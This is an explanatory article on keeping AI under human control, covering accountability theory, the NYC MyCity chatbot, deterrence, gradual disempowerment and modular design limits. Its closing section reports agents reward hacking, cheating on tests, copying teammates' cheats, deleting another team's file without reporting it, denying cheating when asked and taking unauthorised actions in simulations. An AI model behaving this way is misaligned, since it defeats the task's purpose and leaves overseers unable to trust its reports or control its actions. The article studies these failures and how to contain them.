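# Keeping AI under human control: the legal and technical means, and the problem of who answers for harm

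## The terms, and the claim that control rests on accountability

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what an AI system may do, to watch and correct it while it runs, to stop it, and to hold someone accountable when it does harm. The technical means of control include limits built into a system, records of what it did and marks on its output. The legal means include duties of oversight, liability for damage, and regulators who can inspect and fine. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how well these means work. Some see them as ordinary tools that need only ordinary diligence. Others think AI systems are becoming too capable or too opaque to be controlled this way, and a few doubt that people should stay in control at all.

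Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou, AI researchers then at the University of Bath, gave one of the plainest statements of the confident view in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that a stable society needs AI that serves human interests and leaves final authority with people, and that engineers and lawyers already know most of what it takes to keep AI that way. Much of their argument depends on how they define their terms.

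### Intelligence without personhood

The chapter sets a low bar for intelligence. An agent is anything that can alter the world, and a chemical agent qualifies. Computation is the systematic transformation of information from one state to another, a physical process that takes time, space and energy. Intelligence is the kind of computation that turns perception into action, so that an agent can respond to its surroundings. An artefact is something that one or more people build intentionally, and AI is simply intelligence in an artefact. By this test a thermostat is AI, and so is a spellchecker. (The newer term "AI agent" is much narrower. It means an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools or machines, beyond answering a prompt.)

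A moral agent is an agent that its society holds responsible for what it does. A moral patient is an entity that a society expects its moral agents to protect. Bryson and Theodorou stress that both categories vary widely. Countries set different ages for voting, fighting in a war or consenting to sex, and many people have only recently come to regard the climate as something they must protect. Bryson (2019), in definitions on her blog, notes that a family may hold a child or a dog responsible for knowing where to pee, while a government holds only legal persons responsible. Legal persons are entities, human or not, that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued.

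Under these definitions, a very intelligent machine could still be neither a moral agent nor a moral patient, because a society confers both positions and could withhold them. Someone who thinks moral standing depends on facts about a mind, such as whether it can suffer, will object that a society may be wrong about whom it should protect. The definitions do not settle that question, but they describe what a society does, which is enough to work out who is accountable under its laws.

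### Control, responsibility, accountability, liability

People often use these four words interchangeably, and "accountability" has lost the most precision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anybody, so he needed a definition narrow enough to check against the facts.

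Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine or a prison sentence to a ruined reputation. The definition requires only that consequences are possible, not that they follow in every case. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without formal power to punish.

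The narrow definition excludes much of what people call accountability. An organisation that publishes its documents is transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable, since perhaps nobody in particular will read them or ask about them. Control covers any way of directing conduct, including orders, budgets and laws that apply in advance, and Bovens treats accountability as one form of it among several. For example, a software rule that stops a chatbot from answering legal questions is a means of control, but accountability would involve a hearing at which the chatbot's owner has to explain why it lacked such a rule.

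Bryson defines responsibility as something a society assigns to individuals for what they do, and for what they fail to do when others expected them to act. She defines accountability as the capacity to assign that responsibility to the right party. This is looser than Bovens's definition. If a company kept perfect logs that could trace every fault to a person, but no court or regulator ever asked to see them, Bovens would find no accountability. Researchers on algorithms have mostly followed him. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping, adopts his model and counts records as support for accountability where they help an actor give its account to a forum. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which also uses the model, people whose faulty action contributed to a harm are candidates for the role of actor, and people who suffered the harm deserve a place in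 the forum.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise remedy it. It can exist without accountability, and accountability can exist without it. An insurer may settle a claim without anyone explaining what happened, and an official may face a hostile hearing without owing any compensation. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, also distinguishes the two terms in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles. Under this principle, those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should answer for the systems' proper functioning, each according to their role.

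### Who could answer for a chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot illustrates those roles in an ordinary case. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023 to guide business owners through city rules, promising trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of testing it. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of these practices are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) pointed out. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses*, found that it also wrongly answered that an employer may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment. Another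 answer allowed a restaurant to serve cheese bitten by a rat if the customers knew.

A developer builds the system. The work here involved at least two companies. Microsoft's cloud AI service powered the bot, and Nuvalence partnered with the city's Department of Small Business Services on the tool. Managers at either company could answer to the city for what they had tested before release and what they had warned about. A co-founder of Nuvalence spoke about the project on a public panel that March, before the story broke, and told the audience to "expect some bumps".

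The deployer is whoever puts the system into service, which here was the city. Its officials decided to release the bot, and then to leave it online once they knew about the errors. Adams answered for that second decision at a press conference, where he conceded that some answers were wrong and said that finding faults in public is how new technology improves. A city council, an auditor or the voters could have pressed him harder. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how the case puzzled observers, since nobody at City Hall had written code that told the bot to give those answers. In a talk covered in InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026), Bryson offered the rule that people who cannot tell whether a product's outputs are acceptable should not deliver it. By that rule, the case looks less puzzling,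 because the fault lay in releasing the bot, which identifiable people decided to do.

The user gives the system a task. A restaurant owner who asked the city's bot about tips and then kept some would have to answer to the staff and to whoever enforces the wage laws. After the story broke, the city moved more of the responsibility onto such owners by adding a notice that told them not to treat the bot's answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

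A waiter who loses the tips or a tenant who loses the flat never typed a question and owes nobody an explanation. They have the best claim to demand one, but they may never learn that a chatbot had any part in what happened to them, and a forum is of little use to them if they don't know there is anything to ask.

The bot was still running when the administration that launched it left office. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first story, the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city could have switched the bot off at any time after journalists found the fault, but it did so only after a change of government.

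MyCity is among the easiest cases because it had one obvious owner. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard adviser whom Farrar interviewed, and two colleagues propose that the company or agency behind a low-risk system like this should stay responsible for fixing mistakes and compensating anyone harmed. Weinstock worries more about an AI agent that splits one task among thousands of subagents, because no human can then easily reconstruct who or what made any of the decisions.

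### Three claims to test

Bryson and Theodorou's thesis comes apart into three claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

1. Human control of AI is necessary for the long-term stability of society.
2. Control is tractable, by engineering that already exists and by ordinary law.
3. The real obstacles are political will and the lack of agreement on broad existential concerns, that is, on what humanity wants for itself.

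The claim of necessity assumes that law works mainly by deterrence, which works only on someone who can suffer a loss. The claim would be doubtful if a society could hand authority to machines and still keep order and justice.

The claim of tractability is about what people can build. The chapter offers its authors' own method, Behaviour Oriented Design, as one demonstration that a system can be kept within set limits. It also concedes that people have built AI for which no proper accounting is possible, and that there is too much of it. A careless developer with no records therefore does not refute the claim. It might be refuted if careful engineers kept good logs and still could not restrain the system, or could not explain a harm well enough for anyone to assign blame. It might also be refuted by a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable, which philosophers call a responsibility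 gap. Bryson (2025), in *Piercing the AI veil*, objects to that phrase because she thinks it treats AI as a newly discovered disease or species, when it is a technology that people can design and use well or badly.

The claim about obstacles depends on the claim that control is tractable. If control is achievable, failures to achieve it come down to will and agreement, but no amount of will can produce control that is impossible. MyCity fits this view well, since what was missing for 22 months was a decision. But MyCity was a chatbot that its owner could switch off, so it provides little evidence about systems that act on their own.

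### The comparison with companies

Bryson and Theodorou's main reason for thinking that people can govern opaque machines is that people already govern opaque organisations. Companies employ people, who learn, have free will and carry "incomprehensible systems of synapses" in their heads. Some are dishonest or careless. Auditors cannot read their minds, yet companies can show due diligence, meaning the care that a competent organisation can prove it took. They use financial accounts, access permissions and minutes of executive meetings, backed by outside regulators and police. Bryson and Theodorou want AI developers to keep records good enough to show what went wrong and how the system was built in a way that allowed it. They argue that a developer that cannot show due diligence should be liable for what its artefact does. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, had gone further, calling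 the brains of people in banks and governments "far more inscrutable" than any system that humans deliberately build and maintain.

She was still making similar arguments in 2026. In the talk that InfoQ covered, she said that audits under European law examine whether a company followed good practice and how it knew a product was ready, and that nobody is going to audit each neuron in a neural network. In an interview with InfoQ, she placed liability with the whole company, not the individual programmer, and said the company can try to recover the cost from its suppliers by contract. Bovens had described the same approach as one answer to what he calls the problem of many hands, where so many people have contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot sort out who did what. A forum can then hold the organisation itself to account for the result.

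The comparison is weak in one respect, however, because a company contains people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal standing of AI agents, observes that a corporation's responsibility stays tied to identifiable humans, since it acts through its directors and its officers can be personally liable, and that this tie is what lets the law enforce anything against it. An AI system has nobody inside it to question or fine. Bryson and Theodorou would agree, which is why they want responsibility to stay with the people who build, own or operate the system. The precedent of companies therefore supports only the conclusion that ignorance of a system's inner workings does not by itself rule out accountability. It does not show whether records of a machine's behaviour can replace the testimony and personal fear of punishment that help hold a company accountable.

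The authors therefore saw little need for new statutes. From discussions in the United Kingdom they reported that there was "not really a call for changes in legislation", and they expected ordinary enforcement of liability standards to be sufficient, "with a little education and some good hiring". They acknowledged that digital companies operate across borders and can escape any one jurisdiction, a problem no country can solve alone. They thought the treaties and joint enforcement this requires would be laborious but familiar. The European Union has legislated since, and Bryson speaks well of the results. She describes the EU's AI Act as a demand for decent software practice, and its new Product Liability Directive as confirmation that digital products are products. Both descriptions are consistent with her view that AI calls for no exotic principles, although the EU did need new legislation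 to apply existing principles to AI.

The AI of 2019 was also far weaker. GPT-2, a leading language model that year, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about two seconds, on the measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By May 2026, the best models had reached around sixteen hours of expert work on the same measure, the point beyond which the tests were no longer reliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research itself were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

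## Why social order is said to need humans in charge

Bryson and Theodorou give two arguments, in little more than a page, that a stable society needs human control of AI. One is about what people value, and the other is about how law restrains them. Both are replies to people who would hand authority over to machines. Bryson and Theodorou set aside the possibility of simply losing control, because they think the anarchists and nihilists who favour it are unlikely to organise well enough to bring it about. But control could be lost without anyone favouring it, and a later argument, from 2025, describes how.

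### Values that evolved with people

The argument from evolved values starts from the premise that human ethics, desires and even taste in art evolved along with the human species and its societies, and helped both survive. If so, the pleasure people take in food or company serves a purpose only for creatures that live as people do. Bryson and Theodorou see "no coherent sense in having machines enjoy hedonism for us". A society that gave up its own ends so that machines could pursue theirs would gain nothing its members have reason to want. Its members might enjoy seizing resources before anyone else could, but Bryson and Theodorou doubt that most people would endorse that motive once they recognised it.

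The argument's weak step is inferring what people can care about from how their values arose. Sympathy may have evolved because it helped groups survive, yet people now extend it to whales and to descendants they will never meet. A person could also care about the future of machines for its own sake without making a logical error, and some people do hope that machines will succeed humans.

Evolved values give people a reason to keep choosing a society's goals, but much less reason to insist on making every decision. A society could hand over only the means of reaching those goals. For example, a city might let software set its bus timetable, or even its budget, for entirely human purposes.

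### Law and the fear of loss

The argument from deterrence has more steps, and researchers have tested some of them.

1. Social order depends on law, and law works mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong.
2. Dissuasion works only on someone who can suffer a loss.
3. Nobody can rely on a machine to be such a someone.
4. So if machines held authority and no person answered for them, the law would have little hold over those in power.

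Bryson and Theodorou base the second step on biology. Stress and pain affect a person's whole life, and isolation and loss are painful in themselves, which is why prison and disgrace are hard to ignore. They think engineers probably cannot build a machine that suffers so pervasively, and certainly cannot build one and guarantee its safety. In their view, the law can treat even a company as a person only to the extent that punishment deters the people behind it. A shell company prevents this deterrence by separating the people who make the decisions from those who would suffer the punishment, and Bryson and Theodorou expect people to use an AI system with legal personhood in the same way.

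In the economic theory of crime, an offender can be deterred if it weighs the expected penalty against the expected gain, even if it cannot suffer. Engineers could build a machine that does this. But its designer would decide how heavily a fine counts, and a designer who profited from the machine's misconduct could set the weight at zero. The law would still have to deter the human designer, so the third step holds even if machines can respond to penalties.

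### What deters people

The first step is partly an empirical claim, and there is plenty of evidence on it for ordinary crime. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. In California, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and they were arrested about 20 per cent less often than similar people who had narrowly escaped a second conviction. That was the best result he found for long sentences. Tougher sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less on turning 18, when they became subject to adult penalties. A more recent review from the research firm NSI (2024) also ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

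Policing has clearer effects. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and robbery rose sharply, though fraud changed less. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from attempting it.

Even a certain punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". So threats do restrain people, as Bryson and Theodorou say, but the threatened suffering can be fairly mild if it is likely enough.

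One of Nagin's explanations for why arrest deters is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and the respect of friends and family, whatever the court later decides. These losses may be far worse than the official penalty. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, similarly argue that law deters by expressing society's condemnation as well as by imposing sanctions. These social consequences widen the gap between people and machines, because even a machine that could somehow mind a fine would have no family or friends whose respect it could lose.

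### What deters companies

Bryson and Theodorou rely heavily on comparing AI to companies, so companies are a better guide to AI than burglars are. Deterrence looks weaker for companies. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever discovered. At that rate, a fine would have to be three times the gain to stop fraud from being profitable on average.

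In practice, fines seem too small to deter companies. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, finds that even record penalties seldom move a company's share price. The 50 American companies with the highest revenues averaged about 12 violations a year between 2016 and 2020, according to *Sanctioning corporate crime*, and all were repeat offenders. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, two law professors, report in The Regulatory Review's *Is Corporate Criminal Punishment Just Another Cost of Doing Business?* (2020) that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but pay smaller fines in proportion to their size. The money comes from shareholders, who may have had no part in the crime. Lund and Sarin also found rising numbers of suspicious-activity reports, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips about financial firms. But the rise may only reflect more reporting, and the American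 government does not count corporate crimes.

Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* recommends punishing the individuals responsible, but prosecutors have found this difficult. Buell's *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (2024) examined three financial scandals that led to nearly 60 criminal actions in the United States and the United Kingdom, of which only 13 ended in a prison sentence. Over a dozen prosecutions after disasters and frauds at BP, General Motors, Volkswagen and Boeing had produced one prison sentence. Buell attributes this to the difficulty of the cases rather than a lack of will. Prosecutors can most easily prove intent against junior staff, whom juries often see as scapegoats, and responsibility is harder to establish further up the company. City AM's *UK agencies failing to punish top execs for corporate misconduct, report warns*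 covers a campaign group's report that called action against individuals in the United Kingdom "extremely rare" where a company had paid a fine.

Penalising one manager may not deter the next. Admati and her co-authors built a mathematical model in which a company designs its manager's pay to maximise profit after fines, and the manager then chooses how much harmful activity to engage in. Suppose a manager owns 1 per cent of a company and a fraud would earn it $100 million. The manager's share is $1 million, so a personal fine of $1.5 million, if it is sure to be imposed, would leave the manager worse off. If the company doubles the manager's stake, the share becomes $2 million and the manager profits despite the fine. Companies can also insure managers or cover their losses. The model assumes that misconduct is profitable to begin with, so it shows how owners could defeat a penalty but not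 how often they do.

Inspection has a slightly better record than punishment. Schell-Busey and Simpson (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so in every kind of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 106 studies and judged the evidence low quality overall. Buell thinks large-scale measurement is virtually impossible because nobody knows how many corporate crimes go undetected.

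All this fits Bryson and Theodorou's warning that trouble follows when the people who make decisions don't bear the consequences. But it also weakens the first step of their argument, because rich societies have stayed fairly orderly even though the law deters large companies rather badly. Either order needs less deterrence than they suppose, or other things do much to maintain it.

### What law does besides deter

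Some of the law's other functions do not depend on anyone suffering. The law compensates victims, and it coordinates people who only need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. It also incapacitates offenders by locking up those who might offend again. Machines could fit into all three. An insurance fund could pay for the damage they do, software can follow traffic rules, and an engineer can disconnect a dangerous system.

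Bryson and Theodorou reply only to the point about compensation. They argue that if a murderer kills your lover and goes to prison, you feel that you have won, even though you have received nothing like what you lost. You may have regained social status and faith in the system. This argument is convincing for murder but less so for a dented car, because money restores most of what the owner lost. A machine's insurance could pay for the dent as well as a careless driver could. But the payment would give nobody a reason to take more care unless it cost a person money.

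Incapacitation comes too late to prevent the first harm, which is why Nagin describes it as fallout from the failure of deterrence. It also works less well on software, because other copies can keep running after one is shut down. Coordination stops working once somebody gains by breaking the rule. All of these functions assume that a person or an institution has the power to collect the money or disconnect the machine. The argument from deterrence still supports a narrower conclusion than the one its proponents drew. Someone whom the law can hurt has to answer for any machine that can do serious damage, but that person need not make each of its decisions.

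### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why markets, cultures and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper suggests that we underrate this dependence because we have never seen institutions without it. AI could remove it even if every system did what its owner asked.

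The economic part of the argument is that companies make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received about 60 per cent of income for over a century. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose out to those that replaced them. Workers who expected to be replaced would invest less in their own skills, which would speed up the change. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments while companies increasingly catered to other AI-run businesses. In the worst case, those businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

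Culture has also depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Bryson and Theodorou argue that human values belong to humans because values and societies evolved together. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar history to warn that AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep a harmful idea going without healthy people to spread it. Their early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, calls the point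 about culture losing its human constraint a great one.

Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave governments reasons to fund schools and extend the vote, and it gave soldiers and officials the chance to refuse an order. A government that taxed AI profits, automated its police and let AI systems draft its laws would need the cooperation of far fewer people. It could also detect protests and stop them before they grew.

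The paper's present-day parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so can listen less to its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, repeats the comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries and better examples of places where people live well but have little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own army.

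Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who lived on those payments would lose their economic influence over the state and become dependent on it.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Much depends on whether AI will replace human labour or add to it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that many economists expect something like the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers expect AI to replace workers rapidly and cause mass unemployment. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), full unemployment arises only if no company would gain from hiring anyone, even at the lowest wage people would accept. But unemployment in the model can also rise slowly and then jump once companies run entirely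 by AI become cheaper than those with human staff, which could leave little time to react.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans slowly lose power. That assumption needs defending, because unemployed voters and impoverished customers might well interrupt the progress.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, treats politics as the main safeguard. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to people who lose their jobs. This is a fair answer if elections still decide what governments do. But Kulveit and colleagues foresee elections continuing while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate and what the law is. Neither side can cite a country where this has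 been tried.

People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to this idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. But that wealth went to other people, so the example doesn't show that humans as a whole would lose out.

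### Control by which humans

The argument from evolved values requires only that a human set the goals, so a dictator would satisfy it. Bryson and Theodorou assume that existing governments and companies largely serve humanity, but they assume only that "at least some set of humans" controls them.

The argument from deterrence has implications beyond those its proponents acknowledge. It depends on threats restraining the powerful, and a ruler whom nobody can punish is as far out of the law's reach as any machine. The argument therefore supports control by people who are answerable to others, which rules out a dictator but could still allow a fairly small elite whose members keep each other in check.

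The gradual disempowerment argument is the only one that supports control by people at large, but it also rests on the most assumptions. It assumes that AI will replace most human work, that institutions treat people well more because they need them than out of law or habit, and that people will fail to act in time. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post on the forum LessWrong thought the same pressures were more likely to concentrate power in a few humans, or in AI systems with goals of their own, than to disempower everyone. If a few humans ended up in charge, AI would still be under human control, but most people would have lost their say.

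## Designing a system so that it stays within set limits

Engineers often keep a machine within limits by leaving out whatever it would need to exceed them. A lift, for example, has no means of leaving its shaft. Bryson and Theodorou apply the same idea to AI. They discuss design before law because holding developers accountable assumes that they could have built a better-behaved system. They claim it is "not hard to ring fence" the parts of an AI system that its own learning or planning can alter. They add that such limits make a system faster as well as safer, since a learning program with fewer possibilities to explore needs less computation. Animals' learning is limited too. Pigeons can learn to peck for food or to flap their wings to escape a shock, but not to flap for food or peck to escape.

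### Modules and priorities

Behaviour Oriented Design, a method that Bryson introduced in 2001, divides a system into modules. Each module produces one kind of action and gets only the perception and knowledge it needs for that action. In a driverless car, for example, one module might hold the road map, another might track current traffic and a third might control the steering. Reports from many cars can update the traffic module, but neither the traffic module nor the map module can move the car.

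Behaviour Oriented Design grew out of the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose modular robots were the first to move at anything like the speed of animals. Brooks at first allowed his robots no learning or planning because he thought both were too risky. Behaviour Oriented Design allows learning, but only inside the modules that need it. A module may also wrap a commercial AI service, such as a face recogniser.

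Modules can still compete for the same wheels or the same camera, so the designer writes a plan that ranks the system's goals. Bryson called the format POSH, for "parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical". A program known as the planner reads the plan and typically cannot change it. A POSH plan has six kinds of element:

- The drive collection is the top of the plan. It ranks the drives and gives attention to the highest-ranked one that can use it.
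- A drive pursues one goal, such as keeping the battery charged, and keeps its place when another drive takes over.
- A competence is a ranked list of steps within a drive. The planner runs the highest-ranked step whose conditions hold.
- An action pattern is a fixed sequence, such as lining up with a charging dock and then reversing into it.
- An action calls code in a module, for example to start the wheels, and returns at once without waiting for the result.
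- A sense reports a value, such as the battery level, that determines whether a drive or a step can run.

The planner checks which drive to serve, moves that drive's work forward one step, and then checks again. It does this hundreds or thousands of times a second.

### A robot in the hall

For example, the designer of a robot that vacuums a flat might give it three drives, in order of priority: avoid hitting people, keep the battery charged, and clean the floor.

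At the start the battery is at 60 per cent and the hall is clear. The sense attached to the people drive detects nobody within half a metre, and the recharging drive becomes active only when the battery falls to 15 per cent, so the planner selects cleaning. The cleaning competence has two steps, to vacuum any dirt in view and, if there is none, to move on. There is dirt ahead, so the planner calls the action that starts the brush.

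Ten minutes later, after about 300,000 cycles at 500 a second, the battery falls to 15 per cent. Recharging has priority over cleaning, so the planner switches to it, while the cleaning drive stores the point it had reached in the hall. The dock is out of sight, so the recharging competence calls the action that steers towards the dock's last known position.

Then someone steps in front of the robot. On the next cycle the people drive becomes active, and its only action stops the wheels. The battery is still low, but the plan has no way to weigh recharging against avoiding a collision. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels one millimetre between checks, though it takes longer than that to brake. When the person walks off, the planner goes back to recharging, and once the battery is full, to cleaning up the dirt in the hall.

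If the person stays for a long phone call, the robot stays where it is until its battery runs out. A designer could add a step that makes it steer slowly around people, but would have to write that step into the plan, where someone else could read it. For robots with conflicting goals, such as hoovering and entertaining the dog, Bryson and Theodorou also let some drives change priority over time, through modules they compare to moods. The designer can still keep the priority of the drive concerning people fixed.

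The robot could learn the layout of the flat, or use a trained image recogniser to spot people, and neither could reorder the drives. But the people drive depends on that recogniser. If it mistakes a crouching child for a laundry basket, the drive stays inactive and the robot keeps moving. The plan guarantees only which goal comes first given what the robot perceives, and that perception can be wrong. A careful designer would add a bumper switch that stops the wheels without any learning involved.

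### From written plans to trained models

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and most AI agents, has no written plan of this sort. Developers train it on text and then reward it for good answers, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts older automated systems, whose fixed logic gives predictable output, with AI systems whose output is probabilistic and depends on context. A developer can train a language model to put people's safety first, but cannot directly rank that drive above the others inside the network.

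Language models seriously weaken one of Bryson and Theodorou's arguments. They dismissed the fear that a chess program would shoot anyone who came to switch it off, arguing that no chess-learning system represents power switches or has access to guns. A language model has learned from text about switches, guns and nearly everything else people write about, so people can no longer rely on its ignorance for protection. The point about access still holds, because a model by itself only produces text. It can send an email or move money only if someone connects it to software that does so. Behaviour Oriented Design is compatible with controlling that access. If a module can wrap a face recogniser, it can also wrap a language model, with ordinary code limiting which actions the model's output can trigger.

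### An agent that may not pay

Suppose a small firm's accounts office uses an AI agent that is allowed to draft invoices but not pay them. The firm could put that rule in the agent's instructions and rely on the model's training to follow it. Training also covers cases that nobody listed, such as the agent persuading a colleague to make the payment. But it only makes the model tend to respect the limit, and it may fail when a request is unusual or the agent receives a fraudulent message.

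The firm could also enforce the rule outside the model, by giving the agent a login that can create drafts but not make payments. The payment software would then reject any payment the agent attempted, whatever text the model produced. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning each person or program gets only the access its task requires. If the firm later lets the agent pay small bills, a cap of $200 a day would limit the daily loss to that amount. The software can hold larger payments until a clerk confirms them.

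These limits leave gaps. The clerk may approve an invoice that the agent drafted with the wrong account number, because the permission controls who can pay but doesn't check the draft. The permission also offers little protection if the agent can get to the money another way, so the firm has to check everything the agent can access, not just the accounting system.

The firm also needs a stop function. For the robot, this could be a switch that cuts power to the wheels. For the office agent, it would end the program and cancel its login, and it must not depend on the agent to carry it out. Stopping is less useful for software that acts through other people's systems, because it doesn't bring back a payment that has already left the bank. Somebody also has to notice the trouble. Bryson and Theodorou answer the story of the murderous chess program by joking that real developers prefer their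 systems to work while they sleep. That is a fair reply, but it also means that nobody is watching the office agent overnight. A firm that runs agents overnight therefore needs automatic triggers, such as one that freezes the agent after an unusual number of drafts.

### How often trained limits fail

The more often the trained limits fail, the more the firm needs its outside ones. Researchers have mostly measured one kind of failure, reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Developers acknowledge reward hacking in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as examples.

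A developer's own report is weak evidence for comparing its model with a rival's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, offers outside figures for 20 models. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the scores:

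| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

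These scores are rough estimates. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, the nearly eightyfold gap between the best and worst models is too large to be noise, and it suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks like those in the test. A firm might tolerate that rate in an agent that drafts invoices but not in one that pays them.

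A good test score may also not hold in a new setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, the most capable of their time. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did when the cheat was labelled "accepted". After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A firm that replaces its one office agent with twenty that share a folder therefore can't assume that the cheating rate for a single agent still applies.

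*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, in simulations with some of its safeguards switched off. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score on Gray Swan's tracker, but the tracker and AISI's simulations differ too much to show whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

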